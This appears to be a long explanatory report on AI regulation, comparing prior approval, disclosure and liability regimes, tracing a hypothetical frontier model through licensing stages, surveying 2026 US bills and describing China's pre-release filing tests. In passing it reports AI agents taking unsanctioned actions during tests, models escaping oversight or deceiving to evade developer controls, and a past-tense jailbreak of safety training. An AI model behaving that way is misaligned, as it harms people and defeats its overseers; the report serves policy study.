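# Central oversight and pre-deployment testing of neural networks, compared with lighter regulation

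## What do central oversight and testing before release mean, and what are the alternatives?

Central oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that one public authority supervises AI across all sectors and at every stage, from the first training run to everyday use. Pre-deployment testing means examining an AI model for dangerous abilities, faults and weak safeguards before anyone puts it to use. Many proposals combine the two in a system of prior approval, also called licensing or approval regulation, under which a developer must get an authority's permission before training or releasing a model. Lighter approaches rely on developers' public promises, require developers to publish their safety plans, or leave the courts to deal with harm.

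The main argument for the strict model is that a very capable AI system could do damage that no later penalty would undo, while the company that built it collects most of the profit and the public bears most of the risk. A practical objection is that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of safety requirements for such a system or prove that it meets them, so a regulator could impose long delays and shut out smaller firms without making anyone much safer. Even *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed blueprint for prior approval in the United States, ranks the difficulty of demonstrating safety among the most troubling obstacles to its own plan.

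### Why neural networks need testing

A neural network consists of many simple units in layers, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Developers give the network a huge number of examples instead of writing instructions for the task. A training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, and repeats this until mistakes become rarer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes how an image-recognition network can come to detect edges in its first layers and whole faces in deeper ones, though no programmer coded either ability.

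An auditor of ordinary payroll software can find and read the line that calculates overtime. But a large language model, a neural network trained on text, has billions or trillions of weights, and researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output. They also cannot infer the model's faults from its training target, because that target is only a stand-in for what the developers want. For example, predicting the next word of a text differs from giving accurate and helpful answers. Developers correct for this with further training, but the corrections leave unexpected gaps. Researchers had to try putting a harmful request into the past tense to discover that this could get past a model's safety training.

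Much of the evidence about what a model can do therefore comes from testing. Some tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare models. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people act as attackers and adapt their methods to the model they are testing. The results can be inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them anyway with extra safeguards.

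The strictest proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because newer models soon surpass them, lawmakers need a more stable criterion to write into a statute. They often use a compute threshold, which applies legal requirements to models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

### From training data to finished product

To build a model, developers first collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, then clean and filter it. Choices even at this stage affect safety. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the data kept models from learning about biological threats.

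Training then begins with pre-training, in which the network processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and rewards for good outputs, usually alternating this with tests until the model meets their specifications. By early 2026, developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

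The company may then start using the model itself, which is called internal deployment and can begin before any public release. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public, and outsiders know little about how the companies use or safeguard them. A rule that applies only at release does not cover this period.

A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, so it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Or it can publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter. Researchers and poorer organisations benefit greatly from open-weight models, but the developer cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

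Most people use models through products. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that OpenAI built by combining several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other components. Another firm might use the same kind of model in a customer-service line. After release, developers retrain models on new material and connect them to new tools, and they can often improve a model's performance just by letting it compute for longer before it answers. As a result, the system in use may differ a good deal from the one that passed its tests months earlier.

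### Who supervises, when, and who decides

Debates about AI regulation tend to confuse three questions: who supervises developers, when checks happen, and who makes the final decision about a model.

Supervision can lie with one authority or with many. Under a sectoral arrangement, the medicines regulator oversees diagnostic software, the banking supervisor oversees lending models, and no one is responsible for AI as a whole. Existing institutions tend toward this arrangement. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules of the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, and found that four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Sector regulators alone can miss risks in the underlying model, which acquires its abilities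 in training and passes them on to every product built on it. A bank supervisor who sees only the lending tool will not learn that the model underneath can also help to write malicious software. A central authority could examine the model itself, but it would still need the sector regulators' knowledge to judge what a given error means in a hospital or on a trading floor, so the realistic choice is often which body should lead.

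Approaches also differ in when they apply. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for licensing, distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop it. The case for licensing development is that, even before release, thieves can steal a model, insiders can leak it, and companies already use it internally and with hired testers. A later proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would add requirements in stages. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run. Later they might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually they might need permission. Courts, by contrast, deal with harm after it has happened.

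A model can cause harm during testing, before it is released. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, published an account of AI agents that took unsanctioned actions against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues counted nineteen events in ten evaluation runs. Two developers published similar accounts that month. Testing a model that can act on its own is already a kind of use, so it needs safeguards too.

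By default, the developer decides whether to release a model. The companies that released models in 2025 despite inconclusive tests on biological weapons made that judgement themselves, and Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established mechanism for checking such judgements before release. An outside evaluator can supply an independent finding, but that finding can't prevent a release unless someone has promised to act on it or is legally required to. The state can also make the decision itself, through a regulator or a court.

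Central oversight and testing before release can each exist without the other. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a sectoral regulator, yet it must approve a drug before anyone can sell it. A national AI office that only collected accident reports would be a central authority with no power over releases.

### The range of regimes

The table lists the regimes from lightest to strictest. The third column matters most for the dispute over prior approval because it shows who can refuse approval.

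| Regime | What the developer must do | Who can stop a release beforehand | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Pay for harm after it has happened | The developer alone | An injured user sues the maker of a chatbot |
| Voluntary regime | Keep its own promises | The developer alone | The safety pledges that 16 developers signed at the Seoul summit in 2024 |
| Disclosure law | Publish safety plans or report incidents | The developer alone | California's Senate Bill 53 |
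| Risk-based regulation | Meet duties that grow with the possible harm | Depends on the tier | The EU AI Act |
| Mandatory outside testing | Submit the model to independent tests | Depends on what the law attaches to the result | The AI Threat Prevention Act, a US proposal of December 2026 |
| Prior approval | Demonstrate safety and wait for permission | The authority | US approval of new drugs |

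Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it happens. It applies under all the other regimes, since a company that has made promises or published a plan can still be sued. It influences a release indirectly, because the prospect of damages gives the developer a reason to be careful. With AI, a victim may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice, and several companies may share the blame.

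In a voluntary regime, developers agree to testing or safeguards without a legal duty. The Seoul signatories, for example, agreed to publish frameworks for managing serious risks from their most capable models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that the laboratories draft the commitments, define the risks and choose the evaluation criteria, and can revise all three on their own. A developer that spends less on safety also puts pressure on its rivals to do the same.

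A disclosure law makes part of this mandatory. The developer must publish its safety plans or report incidents, but it doesn't need permission to release a model. California's law, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they manage the risks of internal deployment. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws. *Regulating the Frontier*, a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three laws in terms of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

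Risk-based regulation is stricter for AI systems and uses that could do more harm. The EU AI Act is the best-known example. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of AI safety rules, summarises the Act as banning a few practices such as social scoring, requiring transparency about chatbots and deepfakes, and placing heavy duties on systems used for purposes such as hiring or law enforcement. Among other things, providers of these high-risk systems must show before sale that the systems meet legal requirements, through a procedure called a conformity assessment. Providers often carry out this assessment themselves, without an outside body.

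Under mandatory outside testing, an independent party examines the system instead of the developer. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a proposal called the *AI Threat Prevention Act* on 4 December 2026. The proposal would require independent safety tests before developers use or deploy certain systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. According to the institute, no US federal law currently requires a risk evaluation before release.

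Prior approval is the strictest option because the developer has to wait for a regulator's permission. A drug company must run laboratory studies and then several phases of clinical trials, and submit the results to the FDA, whose reviewers usually take six to ten months to decide. Aircraft makers go through a comparable process, in which they agree with the Federal Aviation Administration on tests for a prototype and then show that it passed them. *Certified Safe* describes an equivalent for AI, in which a new federal agency must give approval before training and again before release.

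### Where the categories overlap

Real laws and proposals usually combine more than one row of the table. A risk-based law can require prior approval for its top tier and almost nothing for the rest. *Frontier AI Regulation* recommends something close to this, with licences only for the highest-risk activities, where other rules look inadequate. *Certified Safe* also proposes a risk-based scheme, in which models below a compute threshold are exempt from approval. Someone who favours "risk-based rules" over "licensing" may therefore be rejecting very little, depending on what the rules require for the top tier.

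A law can also make testing compulsory without giving anyone the power to refuse a release. It could require developers to submit every frontier model for examination but allow the examiners only to report what they found. Bodies with roughly these limited powers are common, though testing is mostly not compulsory. Schwab and colleagues report that governments set up almost every evaluation body in their sample without power to act on its findings, and that outside the EU none of the jurisdictions places a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

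Developers began writing safety frameworks voluntarily, and the EU and California have since attached legal duties to them, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets out. Contracts offer an option between voluntary practice and law. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that developers sign up to outside supervision, and that investors, insurers and cloud providers make this a condition of doing business with them. It also concludes that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need a statute with licensing and sanctions, because a laboratory facing an expensive halt to its work could withdraw from the arrangement or move the work abroad.

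The hardest laws to classify let the government block a model without requiring its approval before release. In September 2026, US senators were negotiating a draft that would combine this power with a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The AI company Anthropic has circulated a narrower text. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that blocking would require an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. A judge would have to order the block, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Unlike prior approval, which keeps a model unreleased until the developer has made its case, both drafts would allow release unless the government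 made a case for blocking it in time.

*Certified Safe* plays down this difference. It argues that a regulator able to order recalls effectively controls release, as an approval regulator does. This is partly true for a model on a company's own servers, since few firms would launch a product they expected to withdraw within a week. But the regulator would still have to notice the danger and act on it while the model was already in use. The argument fails for an open-weight model, because a recall order cannot remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

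## How would prior approval work at each stage of a model's life?

The fullest designs for prior approval begin before a model's training and continue for as long as anyone uses it.

In "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would review certain algorithms before companies could sell them. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, licensing entered mainstream politics in 2023, when OpenAI argued that powerful frontier models should require a licence. The same year, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, and two advocacy groups published "Zero Trust AI Governance", which would require companies to show at every stage of a system's life that it is not harmful.

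*Certified Safe* turned the idea into a procedure by adapting type certification, the process the US Federal Aviation Administration uses to approve aircraft designs. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield starts instead from duties that governments had begun to impose by 2024, such as giving notice of large training runs, and proposes tightening each one over time. Suppose a country has adopted all of these proposals, and a company there plans to train a frontier model called Heron.

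### Does the law apply?

The company first has to work out whether the law covers Heron. The usual trigger is a compute threshold, and Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as the figure that had emerged as a standard by 2024. (The European Union's figure is ten times lower.) Engineers can estimate the total in advance with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights the network uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The factor of six comes from the roughly two operations per weight needed to process a token, plus about four more when the training algorithm calculates how to adjust that weight. If Heron uses a trillion weights per token and trains on 50 trillion tokens, the total is 3 × 10²⁶, three times the threshold. GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ by Belfield's figures, so it would have been exempt.

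Compute is a useful trigger for prior approval because a company knows how much it will use before training starts. Researchers often discover what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, which is too late for a rule based on abilities to cover the early stages. Large training runs also need conspicuous and very expensive data centres, so a high threshold affects only a handful of rich companies.

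But computation measures the effort put into training, which is only loosely linked to danger. Suppose that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability each year. A model as capable as Heron would then need 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations after one year and 0.75 × 10²⁶ after two, at which point the law would no longer cover it. Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it covers only a few systems. That would spare ordinary models as training budgets grow, but it would also exempt more models that match earlier frontier systems, even though the arrival of better models does not make them less dangerous.

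A developer can also transfer much of a large model's skill to a small one by training it on the large model's answers. Training a small model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventeenth of the threshold. The formula also leaves out the computation a model uses while answering. A specialised model trained on biological data might be dangerous at a scale too small for any frontier law to cover.

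Lawmakers have tried adding criteria besides compute. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That test would exempt a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. The representatives' next bill, the FRONTIER Act, tied coverage to substantial spending on AI research and development, according to the release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. This closes that gap but would still miss a small firm that adapts a powerful open-weight model. It is sensible to use a compute threshold to decide which models the authority examines automatically, and to let the authority call in a smaller model when tests or incidents raise concerns.

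### Before training

Once the law applies, the company notifies the authority of the planned run, stating how much computation it intends to use, when, and in which data centres. The authority can then assign staff and raise objections while the plan is still easy to change. A company may also plan in good faith to stop just under the threshold, then keep training because the results are good, so the duty to notify must also cover runs that pass the limit unexpectedly.

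It is harder to find companies that send no notice. Belfield proposes that auditors of the largest data centres receive detailed but anonymised reports of how the chips there are used. In one technique, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be being used for an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing else about its work. Inspectors might later visit to check the hardware for tampering. Companies would have a reason to cooperate, because the government could allow only those that accepted oversight to build up large stocks of advanced chips.

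All of this depends on frontier training staying in a few enormous buildings. Belfield concedes that the case for the scheme would be much weaker if companies learned to spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms made such large buildings unnecessary.

The company then submits a risk assessment, with evidence of what it expects Heron to be able to do, the dangers that follow, its plan for testing and its arrangements for protecting the weights. It usually forecasts Heron's abilities by training smaller models and extrapolating from them. This works fairly well for a model's average error in predicting text, but less well for particular skills, such as finding flaws in software, which are what the authority most wants to know about.

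Security belongs at this stage because anyone who steals the weights halfway through training gets a model that no one has approved. RAND, a US research organisation, has defined five levels of protection, of which the third is the lowest that would probably stop a cybercrime syndicate or an insider. In September 2024, Belfield wrote that no company met that level.

*Certified Safe* would first require approval at this stage. Belfield would start with comments from outside assessors, and compares the later permission step to the approval that regulators already require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments.

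Refusing approval before training costs the company far less than refusing it afterwards, but the authority also knows least at this stage because the model does not exist yet. If it bases its decisions on forecasts, it will sometimes stop harmless projects, and its approvals will provide little assurance. It can more reliably judge things that inspectors can verify in advance, such as whether the weights will be secure, whether the testing plan is adequate, and whether somebody has the authority to stop the run.

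### During training and inside the company

Developers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training. The authority could require the company to test Heron each time the computation doubles, at 0.75, 1.5 and 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and send in the results. If the second checkpoint were far better than forecast at breaking into computers, the company would have to pause training and revise its risk assessment.

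A reassuring result from a checkpoint is limited evidence that the finished model will be safe, because the checkpoint has not yet been through post-training and lacks the tools that customers will later connect to the model. Leaving chips idle during testing also costs a great deal, and the company will want to carry on, so the authority needs to decide before the run which results would stop it.

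The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would go beyond testing. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a specified level of meaningful human oversight. In effect, the agency could ban fully automated AI research. The much milder Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides.

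Heron's first users will probably be the company's own engineers. They might give it access to the code base and ask it to help build the next model, months before the public hears of Heron. A full system of prior approval would require clearance for this internal use too. The company would describe what Heron can access on the internal network, which actions need a person's consent, and who reads the logs. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. The groups cited that summer's incidents, in which AI models had escaped human oversight.

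Testing a model is hard to distinguish from using it. An engineer who asks a checkpoint to fix a bug is already using it, and outsiders would never find out. The SAFE AI Act would therefore place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could observe such use. This is better than requiring more paperwork, though evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may come to share its outlook or hope for a job there.

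In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and a government power to block risky training, but Amodei opposes a general pause. A fixed wait is easier to enforce than a judgement about safety, but its value depends on what the testers do with the time.

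### The safety case

The company has to bring its evidence together in a safety case before it can release Heron. A safety case states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each, along with the assumptions that connect them. Belfield takes the idea from nuclear power, where operators need a safety case to build and run a plant.

The company's main claim might be that releasing Heron through its own servers will not appreciably help a novice to make a biological weapon. The company could support this by showing that Heron lacks the necessary knowledge, even when experts try hard to draw it out. If tests show that Heron has the knowledge, the company must argue that its safeguards will stop people from getting it. Only the first argument could justify publishing the weights, because the second fails if a user removes the safeguards.

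A reviewer's main job is to find the weak link between the evidence and the claim. Suppose the company reports that a filter blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests. That sounds safe. But if an attacker tries 200 times, and each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and the attacker may do better by learning from each failure. The company might reply that it suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests. In that case the argument depends on the suspensions, and the company has to show that an attacker can't simply open new accounts.

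An authority could require every model to pass a checklist of tests, or require its developer to submit a safety case. A checklist is quicker to apply and treats companies alike, but it covers only dangers the authority has already thought of, and developers soon learn to pass the tests. A safety case makes the people who know the system best explain why it is safe, and lets the authority demand new evidence when the explanation is poor. But the company chooses which claims to make and how to present them, and a long, well-organised document can make weak evidence look strong, especially to officials who have only a few weeks to read it.

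### Outside tests and the decision

The authority should not have to rely on the company's own results, so independent testers examine Heron as well. Belfield notes that they would need structured access to the model and perhaps the weights themselves. With the weights, testers can retrain the model to remove its refusals and see what it can do without them. But giving testers the weights also creates another place from which somebody could steal the model.

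US proposals differ over who these testers should be. The Great American AI Act would have used "independent verification organizations", private auditors licensed by CAISI. The industry group NetChoice, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, objects that the audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar framework, points out that the private assessors would have to start from scratch. It argues that government testers could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover.

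A private auditor with only five possible clients has a reason not to annoy any of them. Anthropic's draft bill addresses one form of this problem by allowing laboratories to pay their evaluators only if the payment does not depend on the results, as Bot Mutiny reports in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill* (2026). A laboratory could still choose a more agreeable evaluator the next year. An authority that assigned the auditors and collected the fees itself would also remove the auditors' incentive to please laboratories in order to be rehired.

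Government testers may lack the capacity to review every model. The institute warns that a release gate works only as well as CAISI's staff and tools allow. If the authority had three teams and each needed 45 days to examine a model, it could complete about 24 reviews a year. If five developers each submitted six new versions a year, it would receive 30, and the backlog would grow every year. Officials would then have to speed up reviews, hire more staff, or examine fewer models.

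The authority reviews the test results and the safety case, then approves the model, refuses it, or asks for more work. In Belfield's plan, the regulator can ask for more tests, stronger safeguards, or further post-training on different data. The law must also specify what happens when the authority misses its deadline. Automatic approval means an understaffed agency will let models through unexamined, while automatic refusal means it can hold up a safe model without giving a reason. A compromise is a fixed period with one extension, which officials can use only if they name the evidence they are still waiting for.

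Congress considered a bill for a weaker version of this stage, 45 days of early access to new models, but opponents blocked it in September 2026.

### After release

Approval would probably come with conditions. The authority might let the company offer Heron through its own servers but forbid it to publish the weights, and it might require identity checks for customers who want help with virology. It could also limit the first release to a few thousand users. Such conditions would let officials approve a model they would otherwise refuse, but they would work only while the company controls access to the model.

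The company then monitors how people use Heron and reports serious incidents. The definition of an incident determines what it must report. FPF found that the draft Great American AI Act, unlike the state laws FPF compared it with, did not require actual harm, so companies would have had to report near misses. However, the draft left out cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls. The state laws include these cases, and an authority would want to hear about them early. The size of the penalty also matters. The Washington Examiner gives the draft's fine as $1 million per violation, which is less than 1 per cent of the cost of developing a leading model.

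Heron will keep changing as the company updates it. If every change needed fresh approval, trivial updates would overwhelm the authority and delay urgent security fixes. But if approval covered all later changes, a company could get a modest model approved and improve it afterwards. Aviation regulators face the same problem and ask for new approval of major changes to a design. For AI, the company could submit a short notice with each update and rerun an agreed set of tests, and the authority would reopen the case if the results changed by more than a set margin. The authority could again miss a change that the agreed tests don't measure.

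Finally, the authority may have to withdraw a model, and two 2026 proposals focus on this stage. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Senator John Kennedy announced a "kill switch" bill in September, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

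A shutdown order has to cover the copies that engineers use inside the company, which may be the most dangerous ones. It can also do harm if hospitals or electricity companies depend on the model. A good approval system would plan for this, for instance by requiring the company to keep an earlier approved version ready so that customers could switch back within hours. Without such a plan, officials may hesitate to order a shutdown when one is needed.

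### The designs before the US Congress

No federal bill covers every stage Heron goes through. Three bills published or revised by early December 2026 come closest. Hashim and colleagues call two of them, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the strongest and most comprehensive so far. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

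| Design | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests | Who decides | By what standard | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Schiff introduced it on 3 December | Independent verification organisations | The government, by granting or refusing approval | The requirements of a federal licence | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft of 2 December | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a release | Safety standards set by the government | Before internal or external deployment; most rules start after 18 months |
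| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan has published a new version without Obernolte as a formal partner | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards | Through a programme of evaluations |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in 2025; its sponsors were still seeking a vote on AI legislation in September 2026 | An Energy Department programme, with outside evaluators | The federal government | Safety criteria in the bill | Before sale |
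| Anthropic's draft | Confidential text, leaked in October | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | A judge, at the government's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Periodic evaluations; 72 hours to report an imminent risk |
| Amodei's plan | Proposal of November, with no bill | Outside testers and evaluators inside laboratories | The government could block risky training | Mandatory risk assessments | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |

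Of the three newest bills, only the MONITOR Act amounts to a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice of reviewing models. Under the SAFE AI Act, a company would also have to meet the government's standards, but a release would go ahead unless the Commerce Secretary stepped in. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes that emergency power as targeted, for use when a model poses a "serious and immediate danger".

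Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed a strict design a year earlier. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would keep an advanced system off the market until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* adds that a compute threshold would decide who had to take part. Under the text of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the testing programme is also meant to supply Congress with evidence for later regulation. This is a reasonable way to begin when nobody knows the right standards, but companies would be waiting for approval under rules that were still experimental.

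Anthropic's draft differs most from the others in how it treats uncertainty. It would let the government act only against a risk that was both foreseeable and imminent, and Bot Mutiny reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Suppose the tests on Heron are inconclusive, as they were for several real models in 2025, and nobody can tell how much Heron would help a novice build a biological weapon. Under the MONITOR Act, the authority could withhold approval until the company produced better evidence. Anthropic's draft would instead require the government to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent, and the lack of evidence would weaken its case.

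In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Shakeel Hashim, the editor of the newsletter Transformer, therefore argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had promoted since June. The best argument for the court order is that it protects companies from an official who blocks a model for political reasons. But a company can ordinarily ask a US court to review a federal agency's decision after the agency has made it, which also offers protection and keeps a dangerous model off the market during the case. Amodei's November plan would let the government block training, giving it more power than the draft that Anthropic had circulated a month before.

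The biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act, according to Hashim and colleagues, is that most of its rules would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. A company that released a major model every six months would release three in that time. Regulators need time to hire testers and write standards, but Congress could shorten the delay by first requiring developers to report training runs and give government evaluators access, since neither step requires finished standards. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so they would still have a reason to be careful after satisfying the evaluators.

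Lawmakers' attitude to state AI laws has changed quickly. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden them for three years, as the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) indicates. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with uniform national rules meant to prevent a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Stan reports that the Senate negotiators' September draft would also have overridden state AI laws. None of the three newest bills would override stronger state laws, so a developer might have to satisfy both California's rules and federal ones. This adds cost but leaves some protection in place if the federal regulator is slow or timid.

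Congress has passed none of these designs. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will control the next Congress. Of the three newest bills, only the SAFE AI Act, which has a Republican sponsor in Maloy, has support from both parties.

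## What have China and Russia required before release?

China has checked public AI services since August 2023, while the US Congress is still debating whether to check models at all. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must test it, mainly for political and other unlawful content, and file the results with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It does not have to file anything to train a model or use it internally. Russia proposed broad controls in March 2026 but had abandoned most of them by July.

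### Which Chinese services must file

China's pre-release requirement comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued with six other central government departments. The Measures apply to anyone who offers the mainland public a service that generates text, images, audio or video, including through a programming interface. But only services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" need a security assessment and a filing.

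The Measures do not define that phrase. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of Chinese AI law by the firm Han Kun, traces it to earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. The filing system thus extends China's existing controls on online media to a new technology, which explains much of what the tests cover.

Companies, universities and other bodies are exempt from the Measures if they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A bank can use an unfiled model to draft internal reports. A laboratory can train a frontier model and use it to help build the next one. The Measures do not require it to notify anyone, and they contain no compute threshold.

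China therefore falls well short of central oversight at every stage. The CAC runs the filing system, but several other departments also supervise AI, including those for education, policing and broadcasting. The CAC can have other agencies block a service from abroad that breaks the rules.

### The provider's own assessment

In February 2024 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, explained how to carry out the assessment in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). The provider can assess its own service or hire an outside firm. For each requirement, the assessor records whether the service conforms and gives evidence. An assessor that uses its own method must prove that the method works as well as the prescribed one. Three senior people must sign a report prepared in-house: the company's legal representative, the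 manager in charge of the assessment and the person responsible for its legal part. One person can fill two of these roles. The company submits the report when it files.

Most of these rules now appear in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. "GB/T" means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but it exists partly to support filing, so companies have good reason to follow it. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it, so some of the companies under supervision helped set the pass marks.

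The work starts with the training data. Before collecting material from a source such as a website, the provider examines a random sample and rejects the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It checks again after collecting the material. The standard then sets these tests:

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
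| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

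The provider writes the test questions itself. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions to test the model's answers, and must update the bank every month. It also keeps a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which it updates every week.

The standard lists 31 risks. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks that concern political content or discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to

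17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130

so the provider can choose the topics of the remaining 870 questions, and it has an obvious reason to choose easy ones. The pass mark also applies to all the answers together. If a bank of 2,000 has 50 questions on separatism, a model that answers every one of them unacceptably loses only about 2.5 percentage points and can still pass. The users may see fewer bad answers than the test does, though, because the 90 per cent refers to the model's raw output, and the provider must also screen what users type.

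### What the tests look for

Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting separatism or terrorism, and spreading pornography or false information. Another nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or revealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of personal rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two concern inaccurate or useless answers in services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

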